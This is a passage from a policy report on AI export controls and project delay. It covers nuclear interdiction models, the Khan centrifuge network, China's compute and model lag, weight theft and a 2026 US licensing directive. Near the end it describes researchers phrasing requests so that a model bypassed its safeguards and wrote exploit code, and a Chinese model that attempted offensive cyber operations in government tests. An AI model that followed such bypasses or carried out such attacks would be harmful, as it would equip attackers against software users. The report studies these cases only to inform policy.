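The embargo causes a longer delay if it comes as a surprise. If it starts in month 6, a domestic order placed then would arrive in month 26, so the developer waits for the foreign chips and finishes in month 30, nine months late. The delay is also nine months if the developer expects the embargo but the domestic chips are only half as fast. Training on them would take 12 months and end in month 32, so the developer would again wait for the foreign chips.

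Two delays that are harmless separately can matter together. The slack can absorb a three-month delay in either memory for the chips or packaging, but if both happen, the model is three months late. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2026), in *The Project Scheduling Interdiction Problem with Delay Groups*, study cases in which one cause slows many tasks. Their examples include the Boeing 787, where shortages of shared parts such as fasteners held up many assembly tasks at once and contributed to years of delay. A ban on servicing chipmaking machines could work similarly, because a factory uses one manufacturer's machines at many steps.

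### A model of a nuclear-weapons project

Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2009), in *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project*, modelled a contest between an interdictor and a country that is secretly building its first nuclear weapons. As in the network game, the interdictor moves first, but it lengthens tasks instead of closing links, for example with an embargo on a special furnace. The builder replies by paying to speed up other tasks or by choosing a different technology for enriching uranium, the step that makes it usable in a bomb. In simplified form, the model is

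max over x of (min over D, E, S of S_end), with S_j ≥ S_i + d_i − E_i + delay_i · x_i

S_i is the time when task i starts, d_i is its normal duration, and E_i is the time the builder saves by spending more on it. The interdictor sets x_i to 1 to obstruct the task, which then takes delay_i longer. D is the builder's choice of technology. The condition applies whenever task j cannot start until task i finishes. Both sides have limited budgets.

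Brown and colleagues show that attacking tasks on the critical path can be a mistake, although military planners who saw the problem typically wanted to do so. In their small example, obstructing any critical task makes the project two weeks late. Obstructing another task, which has two weeks of slack, lengthens that task by six weeks and makes the project four weeks late. The chips in the example above were this kind of target because the developer's critical path originally ran through data and engineering.

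The case study concerns a hypothetical medium-sized developing country with nuclear power stations, its own uranium and good universities. Its project has about 200 tasks and a choice of three enrichment technologies. The interdictor uses only non-military means. The costs are fictitious, so the results help explain how such a contest works but are not a forecast for any real country.

| Interdictions allowed | Weeks to finish with a budget of $380 million | Weeks to finish with a budget of $480 million |
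|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 260 |
| 1 | 316 | 312 |
| 2 | 350 | 340 |
| 3 | 352 | 352 |
| 4 | 368 | 368 |

One interdiction delays the builder by about a year, and two delay it by 90 weeks at the lower budget. Further interdictions add less delay, although the computer did not prove that it had found the best plans, and the figures for three and four interdictions could be up to 22 weeks too low. An extra $100 million saves the builder about ten weeks when it faces two interdictions.

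Keeping the interdictions secret adds little delay. Brown and colleagues give a completion time of 348 weeks (slightly less than in the table) when the builder knows about the two interdictions and adapts to them, and 356 weeks when it never notices them. Adapting helps so little because all three technologies include a step called cascade loading, which every best interdiction plan in the model obstructs, like the port that every route passed through in the earlier network example. Blocking just one technology would mainly cost the builder money, because at full speed all three take 192 to 196 weeks, but their costs range from $108 million to $318 million.

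The model assumes, in the interdictor's favour, that the interdictor will learn which of the three technologies the builder has chosen before having to act. A single interdiction in the table can therefore mean obstructing one task in each technology. Other assumptions favour the builder. For example, the interdictor makes all its moves before the project begins, whereas a real one could watch and strike again. *Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks* covers that possibility by comparing plans fixed in advance with plans that adapt as the project goes on.

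### Libya and the Khan network

Most secret enrichment programmes since the 1970s have used gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the lighter uranium needed for a bomb from the heavier kind. A plant needs hundreds or thousands of them. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge designs from Urenco, a European uranium company, and set up a network of foreign suppliers for Pakistan's programme. He later used the network to sell the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

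Pakistan could already replace some foreign parts in the 1970s. NonPro Archive's *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023) summarises a 1978 British file about an order for inverters, which supply centrifuges with high-frequency power. According to the file, the buyer already had similar inverters and knew enough to have an ordinary electronics firm make more. But the file stresses the jobs and profits that the manufacturer, Emerson, would lose if the order were cancelled, so it may understate what cancelling it would have achieved.

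Libya was much more dependent on its suppliers. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a report by the UN's nuclear inspectors, describes how Libya worked with a foreign expert from the early 1980s until 1992 without producing a working centrifuge. Khan offered to sell his technology in 1984, but a Libyan official thought it too demanding for the country. Libya later bought it anyway and had one centrifuge working by October 2000. It then ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type. Large quantities of parts began to arrive in December 2002, but none of the rotating parts came.

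American and British intelligence agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya, and they let the network continue until it seemed dangerous, according to Montgomery in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*. In October 2003, US and Italian authorities stopped the German ship BBC China in southern Italy on its way to Tripoli. They removed five containers holding thousands of centrifuge parts made at a factory in Malaysia (RUSI, *AQ Khan Redux?*, 2023). They missed another container, which reached Libya in March 2004, according to inspectors quoted by the Mail & Guardian (2004).

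Losing the cargo may have delayed Libya very little. The programme was still waiting for rotating parts, so unless the containers held those, Libya probably had time to replace what was seized. The seizure was more valuable as evidence. It let American and British negotiators show Libya how much they knew without exposing their informants, and Libya publicly gave up its weapons programme two months later. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*, the seizure also led to a raid in Johannesburg, where investigators found a system for running 1,000 centrifuges.

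Libya might have given up without the seizure, because secret talks had already been going on for six months (Mail & Guardian, *Uranium kit seizure pushed Libya to come clean*, 2004). By then it had spent about 20 years on the programme without enriching any uranium. Libya's own weaknesses probably caused most of that delay, but it meant diplomats were negotiating with a country that had no bomb.

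### Iran and North Korea

Iran received centrifuge drawings and samples from Khan's network in the late 1980s. According to Montgomery, it recognised that the design was poor but could not test a machine based on a new one until 2009. Export controls had become stricter in the meantime. The Arms Control Association's *The Road Ahead for Export Controls* explains that supplier countries began to control dual-use (civilian and military) goods in 1992, after inspectors found that Iraq had bought much of its nuclear equipment from Western companies.

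Export controls were only one of Iran's problems. Its plans were incomplete, some of its parts were second-hand or broken, its programme was badly managed, and saboteurs attacked its machines with the Stuxnet computer virus, so nobody can say how many of those 20 years were due to the controls.

The delay allowed time for diplomacy. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges by 2014, when it was negotiating limits on its programme with six world powers. They reached an agreement in 2015, but the United States withdrew in 2018. By October 2023, Iran had developed at least ten models of centrifuge and enriched thousands of kilograms of uranium to various levels, according to RUSI.

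North Korea moved faster. It received around two dozen centrifuges from Khan's network in about 2000 and was probably making its own parts by 2009. In 2010 an American visitor saw what appeared to be about 2,000 centrifuges running at a plant there. But stopping Khan's deliveries would not have delayed North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, because that bomb used plutonium, which North Korea produced without centrifuges.

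### Can a determined state do without suppliers?

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly all states can now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any parts that suppliers could control. According to an MIT News interview, *3 Questions*, Kemp studied 21 centrifuge programmes and concluded that the technical barrier had disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment plants as having done so without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) gives the number as 14. Kemp therefore wants governments to pay more attention to why states seek nuclear weapons.

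According to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, an early study for the US Atomic Energy Commission similarly found that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant, but would need help from more experienced countries to do it quickly.

Kemp does not want to abolish the controls, and accepts that they force states to spend time developing the technology and solving problems themselves. They also make it harder to build high-performance centrifuges and add to the difficulties of badly run programmes such as Libya's. Kemp's evidence is therefore strong against the claim that controls prevent states from building centrifuges, but much weaker against the claim that controls delay them. We cannot tell from a list of countries that succeeded on their own how much sooner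 they would have succeeded with free access to suppliers.

Montgomery replies that foreign technology did not help its buyers much. The machine Khan copied was complicated, and his plans lacked the practical knowledge of the engineers who had designed it. Pakistan dropped plans for a simpler centrifuge in favour of Khan's. Kemp estimates that the resulting design took six years to complete, compared with an average of two for countries that developed simple machines on their own. The gap may partly reflect differences between the countries, since those that seek help are often the least able to manage without it.

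If Montgomery is right, an effective embargo could have sped up Pakistan's project by keeping it on the simpler path. This is less plausible for Libya, which had already spent a decade failing to build a working machine. Whether blocking a supplier delays a project therefore depends on how good the builder's next-best option is.

Kemp's argument also depends on the technology needed for a bomb having stayed the same while industry improved almost everywhere. A country that learns to make a 1960s centrifuge can enrich uranium for a bomb. But AI chips have kept improving, so a country that learns to make an Nvidia A100 in 2026 is still far behind its competitors.

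### When delay is worth having

Delay is valuable only if somebody uses the time well. Brown and colleagues wanted it because diplomacy can take months or years. If talks had a 3% chance of succeeding each month, five extra months would give them a 14% chance (1 − 0.97^5), and the 90 weeks (about 21 months) from two interdictions in the model would give them a 47% chance. With AI, governments and companies could use the time to fix the software flaws that a new model might exploit, or to learn how to control such models.

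Delay also matters if the developer needs the capability by a deadline. In the first example, a five-month delay makes the developer miss a deadline at month 24 but not one at month 30.

A delay can also matter because a lead compounds. Suppose a follower makes the same series of advances as the leader, always five months later. The table shows how many advances behind the follower is each time the leader completes one.

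| Steps the leader has completed | Follower's gap if steps take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months | Follower's gap if steps take 3, 6, 12 and 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 steps | 1.0 steps |
| 2 | 0.8 steps | 0.8 steps |
| 3 | 1.3 steps | 0.4 steps |
| 4 | 2.1 steps | 0.2 steps |

The lag stays at five months throughout. If progress speeds up, perhaps because AI systems do more of the research, the follower ends up two steps behind. If progress slows, the follower has nearly caught up by the fourth step. The measured gap between US and Chinese models is a matter of months, so its importance depends heavily on whether AI progress speeds up or slows.

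The argument that late arrival is harmless assumes the second pattern, in which AI progress levels off. In that case, a Chinese developer that is a year late will eventually have almost the same models as its American rivals, and China may also have a stronger chip industry of its own. The delay will have mattered only if the leader used its temporary advantage to gain something lasting, such as customers who stay or a military position that is hard to reverse.

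This reasoning applies to competition, where the follower's distance behind the leader matters. But some capabilities are dangerous in themselves. A country that gets a nuclear weapon ten years late still has a nuclear weapon, whatever progress its rivals have made, so the value of the delay depends entirely on what others do in those ten years.

The same obstruction may also cause less delay the next time. In the first example, the domestic supplier needed 20 months partly because it had to build a factory. If it can fill the next order in 12 months, the chips will be ready before the data and engineering are. The embargo will then not delay the next model, unless the domestic chips have fallen further behind the foreign ones.

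## Whether fewer chips mean weaker models

The examples of delay assumed that a developer without enough chips finishes its model late. For this to apply to China, the controls must leave it with less compute than it would otherwise have, and less compute must mean weaker models or less use of them. The controls would then lengthen China's lag, the time between a capability appearing in the leading models and appearing in Chinese ones.

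### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk estimated China's total in two ways in 2026 and got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents both times. One estimate adds up the chips by route. ChinaTalk gives these central figures and 90% ranges:

| Route | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
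| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

About 1.8 million of these are in China, and renting adds another 56%. Counting in H100-equivalents understates the legal purchases, which include nearly 1.5 million H20s. These count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because Nvidia reduced their arithmetic speed. But the H20 still has fast memory, and according to ChinaTalk, it may be better than an H100 at running finished models.

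Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a much smaller share. It estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while Google alone owned about 25%. But it leaves out smuggled and rented chips, and Huawei is the only Chinese chipmaker it counts. Out of a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, ChinaTalk's figures give China about 9%, or 14% if rented chips are included.

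ChinaTalk's other estimate starts from what people in China use AI for. Chatbots, business software, recommendation feeds, surveillance and other uses need about 237,000 H100-equivalents running at every moment. Chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time, so China needs about 431,000 of them, plus 128,000 for training. ChinaTalk then assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has ever acquired are in use at any moment, which implies a total of 2.8 million. The total would be 1.9 million at 30% and 5.6 million at 10%.

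So the agreement between the two estimates is weak confirmation. The demand estimate also seems to allow for idle time twice, because the 431,000 and the 128,000 already include idle chips. Only about 271,000 of those chips would be busy on average (237,000 serving users and 34,000 training), and dividing that by 20% gives about 1.4 million.

An early forecast for 2026 put China's chip acquisitions at the equivalent of about 320,000 B300s, or somewhat over 700,000 H100s. Legally imported H200s made up about 60% of the total and Huawei's chips about 25%, and the rest were smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad through proxies. That mix now looks wrong, because Beijing has held back purchases of the H200 and Epoch AI's later estimate of Huawei's output exceeds the forecast total for all sources.

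### What China would have had without the controls

Nobody can observe this, but Nvidia's past sales give some idea. The company said in late 2023 that China and the other places covered by the new licence rules had generated 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. China's share might have fallen anyway as American companies began to spend far more on AI. The table shows what different shares of the 20 million H100-equivalents would imply.

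| China's share without controls | Its compute | Change with controls, chips in China only | Change with controls, including rented chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 million | −9% | +42% |
| 15% | 3 million | −39% | −5% |
| 20% | 4 million | −55% | −29% |

The last column makes China's position look better than it is, because Chinese companies would probably have rented some chips abroad even without the controls. If the true share is near 20%, the controls have greatly reduced China's compute. If it is near 10%, the controls had little effect by the end of 2025, though the November 2026 rule now threatens China's access to rented chips too.

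The controls also widen the gap by leaving more chips for the rest of the world. Nvidia has mostly sold every advanced chip it could get made, so a chip that China did not buy usually went to someone else. If China's share of compute fell from 20% to 9%, the rest of the world went from having four times as much as China to about ten times as much.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese, so their lag behind closed models is a rough guide to China's lag. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding the day a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the best closed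 model, Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day, and will keep growing until there is a better open model or a new test result. Any single measurement of the lag therefore depends a lot on who released something last.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an average over several months, which avoids this problem. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares the models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Two government bodies look for the closed model that performs most like a given open one: the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

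| Source | What it compares | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General index, average for January to May 2026 | Best at the time | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | Best at the time | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | General ability, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
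| AISI | Cybersecurity, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have a longer lag in cybersecurity than in general ability, but CAISI finds the opposite, so it is unclear whether they are especially far behind at hacking.

The British and American institutes' joint test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 does suggest a wide gap between it and the best American models. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) asked the model to develop attacks using 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten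 attempts, while the two strongest American models completed it in six and seven.

Moonshot's own results looked much better. On the 35 benchmarks it published, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Moonshot chose those benchmarks, and developers know which tests buyers look at. The institutes tested only hacking, turned off the American models' safeguards to find the most those models could do, and did not convert the gap into months. The Decoder suggests that the weak cyber results may be due to distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs.

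Whether the lag appears to be shrinking can depend on the test. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (June 2026) extended the trend on one popular index and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December. But the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index.

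All these figures compare public releases, so they miss any stronger models that companies keep to themselves. A three-month lag may also leave the follower further behind than it used to, because progress may have sped up. OpenAI has published how well 13 of its models predicted text from the company's own code before they were trained to act as assistants. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the models' prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since. At the newer rate, three months bring as much improvement as 21 months did before. This evidence covers only one company and one measure.

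### What a benchmark score leaves out

A benchmark tests one copy of a model, so it doesn't measure how many copies a country can run. A copy of Kimi K3 needs 35 H100s at one byte per weight. A country with a million H100s could run about 28,600 copies at once, and one with ten million could run about 286,000. Both would get the same score, but the country with more chips could serve ten times as many users or put ten times as many AI agents to work on software and research.

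Training and running a model therefore put very different demands on a country's stock of chips. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. China can easily find enough chips to train some good models and still have too few to use them as widely as it wants. ChinaTalk estimates that the world's use of AI grows about fivefold a year. If China's use grew at that rate, the country would need about 11 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and it is likely to have less than half that.

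### If algorithms matter more than chips

The main reason to doubt the link between compute and capability is that better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

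China could easily do a training run of 10^26 operations. At 40% of peak speed, 30,000 H100s could finish one in about 96 days, and 30,000 is about 1% of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total. Controls that halved the total would still leave plenty for such a run.

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Anson Ho and colleagues put the factor at about six in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Suppose a follower can use only a fraction f of the leader's training compute, and the amount needed falls by a factor of g each year. The follower can match the leader's model after

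lag in years = ln(1/f) / ln(g)

| Follower's training compute | Lag if g = 3 | Lag if g = 6 | Lag if g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the leader's | 8 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| A tenth of the leader's | 25 months | 15 months | 7 months |

The table assumes that the follower learns every new algorithm as soon as the leader does and never gets more chips. The faster algorithms improve, the less time a given shortage of chips sets the follower back. If g is six, a follower with about 64% of the leader's training compute should lag by three months. China's share of the world's chips is far lower than 64%, but a developer can concentrate its best chips on one training run.

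Kaplan's figure covers only "most" Claude models, so the largest ones may have used more compute. Vladimir Nesov pointed this out in reply to backslashN, who worried in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure was bad news for any attempt to slow the spread of AI through compute. Anthropic also believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to its co-founder Sam McCandlish in 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A Chinese developer that doesn't know Anthropic's methods might need several times as much compute for an equally good model.

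Algorithms and compute are also hard to separate. Many new methods help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). A developer limited to small runs would gain little from a method that saves 10% in a small run and 75% in a large one, even if the leading developer published every detail.

### What developers do with the rest of their chips

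Developers buy far more compute than a frontier model appears to need. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million H100-hours at 40% of peak speed, which would cost about $140 million at an illustrative $2 an hour. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, about 70 times the cost of that run.

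Much of that goes to serving customers, and much of the rest goes to experiments. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms largely by trying many ideas on real chips, so a chip shortage can slow the progress that is supposed to make chips matter less. Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that limiting research on AI capabilities to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

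ChinaTalk's figures suggest how scarce research compute could be in China. It estimates that all AI training there, including experiments and failed runs, takes about 298 million H100-hours a year. That is over a hundred times what DeepSeek reported for its V3 model, but only enough for about four training runs of 10^26 operations. These figures are guesses about demand, so they can't show whether developers would do more with more chips.

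The reply about research is weaker when a follower can learn the leader's results without repeating its experiments, by reading a paper, hiring one of its researchers or working them out from the finished product. So the controls slow Chinese research most where American companies keep their methods secret.

Chinese developers have complained of a chip shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's engineers wrote in their late 2025 report on DeepSeek-V3.2 that the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because they had trained it with less compute. Moonshot's decision to turn away new subscribers in July 2026 is better evidence of a shortage because it cost the company money.

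Chinese companies can blame a disappointing model on a chip shortage. ChinaTalk points out that they also have reasons to report using fewer chips than they did, since a low number makes them look efficient and attracts less attention from officials enforcing the controls. Outsiders therefore can't accept either the complaints about shortages or the reported training costs without other evidence. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* describes Moonshot as competing with Anthropic and OpenAI with "far, far fewer resources". That is consistent with a shortage that limits how much AI the company can sell more than it limits the quality of its best model.

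### Comparisons that could isolate the effect

It is hard to judge the controls' effect by comparing the lag before and after them. In cybersecurity, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, so the gap narrowed while the controls were in force, but it might have narrowed faster without them. There is also no good starting point, because Nvidia could legally sell China chips nearly as good as its best until October 2023, and the tests of that time were far easier. The four tests that SemiAnalysis uses to define the state of the art in mid-2023 include one of school maths problems and one of multiple-choice questions.

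Some developers trail the frontier even though no export control applies to them. Amazon is one of the largest owners of AI chips, yet Raschka put its open-weight model, Ergo, 177 days behind the best closed models, almost twice as far behind as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Having plenty of chips is evidently not enough to reach the frontier. We can't infer from this how Moonshot would do with Amazon's chips, because the two companies differ in their staff, their methods and how much they care about having the best model.

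Comparing Chinese developers with one another would remove some of those differences. If chips matter, a company with a large cluster in Malaysia should build better models than one that depends on Huawei chips. But companies that can afford such clusters can also hire the best engineers, and promising developers can borrow more easily to buy chips.

Sudden rule changes are more useful because they affect some developers much more than others for reasons unrelated to their talent. The H20 restriction of April 2025 was one such change, but developers used that chip mainly to run models, and smugglers soon offered replacements. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres is a better test. Researchers could compare developers that had rented heavily abroad with those that trained at home, and see whether the renters release weaker models, raise prices or tighten limits on users after February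 2027.

Even that comparison would be rough. Only a handful of Chinese developers train frontier models, and each releases a major one only every few months, so one late release could swing the result. Developers that lose their rented chips will also try to get chips inside China, which would raise prices for those that never rented. The rule would then hurt both groups, and the difference between them would understate its effect.

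## Model weights: controlling something that can be copied

A developer short of chips could skip training if it obtained a trained model's weights. It would need only one copy, since it could make as many more as it liked.

### One copy is enough

Suppose a smuggler sends five shipments of chips and customs officers have a 50% chance of stopping each one. On average, half the chips arrive. Now suppose five people independently try to take the same file abroad, at the same odds. The chance that at least one succeeds is

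1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 97%

To bring that down to 10%, the authorities would have to stop about 98% of attempts. They have never seized more than a quarter of the estimated cocaine flow through Central America.

The same arithmetic applies to the organisations that hold a copy. If ten of them each have a 3% chance of leaking the file in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%. Over three years it is 60%. These percentages are invented, since nobody knows the real ones, but they make it possible to compare some changes:

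| Ten holders | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| Each has a 3% risk | 26% |
| The same, plus a 10% chance of a serious flaw in software they all use | 34% |
| The same, but a shared safeguard halves each holder's risk | 14% |
| Nine have a 1% risk and one has a 20% risk | 27% |
| Each has a 1% risk | 10% |

One careless holder can therefore undo the work of nine careful ones.

Shared software can make a leak less likely. If each holder's 3% risk came entirely from one flaw common to all ten, either all of them would leak or none would, and the chance of any leak would be 3% instead of 26%. Ten leaks of the same file do little more harm than one. Likewise, if all five couriers relied on the same trick and the authorities had a 50% chance of knowing it, the chance that at least one gets through would be 50% instead of 97%, though a thief who fails once will probably try another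 method.

### Publication

Weights spread when the developer publishes them, when someone steals them, or when the developer lets a partner host them in another country. Publication spreads them furthest. The leading open-weight models of 2026 include the Chinese models Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro from Moonshot, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. The best American open-weight model is Amazon's Ergo. These open-weight models trail the best closed models by months.

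Some open-weight models are much smaller. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B has 27 billion weights, about a hundredth as many as Kimi K3, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran it on a laptop.

Border controls cannot recall a published file. The Chinese government could order Moonshot to take Kimi K3 down, but anyone who had already downloaded it could put it back up. The US government has even less power over a file that a Chinese company publishes in China. It could penalise American firms that host or use the model, but that would not affect anyone else's copy.

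A developer that publishes a model's weights also gives up control over its safeguards, which are easier to remove with access to the weights. Kimi K3's safeguards may have been weak to begin with. Woodward and Rogoyski note that they did not stop the model from attempting offensive operations in tests by the British and American institutes.

This independence also helps defenders. When Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, investigated an intrusion in July 2026, it used GLM-5.2 on its own servers for the analysis. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this kept the attackers' data, and the passwords and keys mentioned in that data, inside the company.

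### Theft

A thief does not apply for an export licence, so protection against theft depends on the holder's security. The best-known scale for this comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND study by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues. It defines five levels by the attackers a developer could probably keep out:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Budget for the attack |
|---|---|---|
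| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

A training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, excluding research. A state could therefore find it worthwhile to spend far more than $10 million to steal the weights, so level 5 is the relevant level for the most valuable models. Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that no developer could reach it yet, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

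Weights have leaked before, though the known cases involve less valuable models. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later the weights were on a public file-sharing network. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. In both cases the developer had given copies to outsiders, which increases the number of holders in the sum above. In October 2022 intruders broke into the systems of NovelAI, a small American company, and stole its image-generating model, which was soon circulating online.

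No theft of a leading developer's best weights is publicly known. That is weak evidence that none has happened, because a state that stole them would have good reason to keep quiet and the developer might never notice. Companies that run models for others are also targets. Criminals broke into Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company with more than 10,000 customers, twice in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that they took datasets and other AI-related data, but does not mention weights.

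Stolen weights can be put to use sooner than the centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan stole. Pakistan needed years to turn those designs into working machines. A model's weights are already the finished product, so a competent team with enough chips could probably have them running within days or weeks.

### Hosting abroad and the 2025 classification

Developers have good reasons to store weights in other countries. Customers get faster answers from a nearby data centre, and the United States may not have enough sites to serve them all. But every site is another place where the weights can leak.

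The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created an export classification for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave two reasons for reviewing every license application strictly. First, even one diversion could do extreme damage, since a terrorist group that got the weights might keep the model's abilities permanently. Second, ordinary computers can store and send the file, so after one leak, another would be hard to prevent.

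Officials would normally have approved licences for 18 allies and refused them for everywhere else. Companies based in the United States or those 18 countries could also store weights in most of the world without a licence if they met security conditions. These included limits on how fast data could leave the system, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The rule did not restrict customers' use of the models over the internet.

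It also exempted every open-weight model. The agency argued that these models benefited small research groups and companies, that they were weaker than the best closed models, and that none was known to have been trained with as many as 10^26 operations. A further exemption covered any closed model less capable than the best open one, because there was little reason to steal a model when a better one could be downloaded. That was sensible, but it made the control's coverage depend on the pace of open releases. Open-weight models were only months behind, so the classification would not have covered any closed model for long.

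CSIS pointed out that the rule, which was meant to keep weights secret, would have given some foreign developers a reason to publish them. The rule also applied to closed models that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology, so a developer in India or the Gulf could have escaped it by publishing its weights.

The threshold has aged badly too, since by Kaplan's account most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it.

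According to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, exporters did not have to comply with the rule until 15 May 2025. The Commerce Department abandoned it before then, so it was never tested in practice. By the time BIS formally removed the classification in November 2026, the government had tried a very different kind of control.

### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for selected partners to use in finding and fixing security flaws. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to phrase requests that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

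On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model, even someone living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government did not publish the letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two legal grounds: a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and a power to require licences where foreign military intelligence might get hold of an item. The concern was plausible, since Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting flaws than almost any human expert. But the military-intelligence rule names particular countries, such as China and Russia, while the order covered foreigners from every country.

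Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) made several objections:

- The bypass was narrow, and the flaws it turned up were minor and already known.
- Perfect resistance to such tricks is probably impossible at present, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers.
- The government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

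Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7. It had an obvious interest in that result, but if the result is right, foreigners could already download anything the order denied them. In the government's favour, officials could not have known on 12 June what else the technique might make possible, and Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.

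Others wondered why the order applied to only one company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February.

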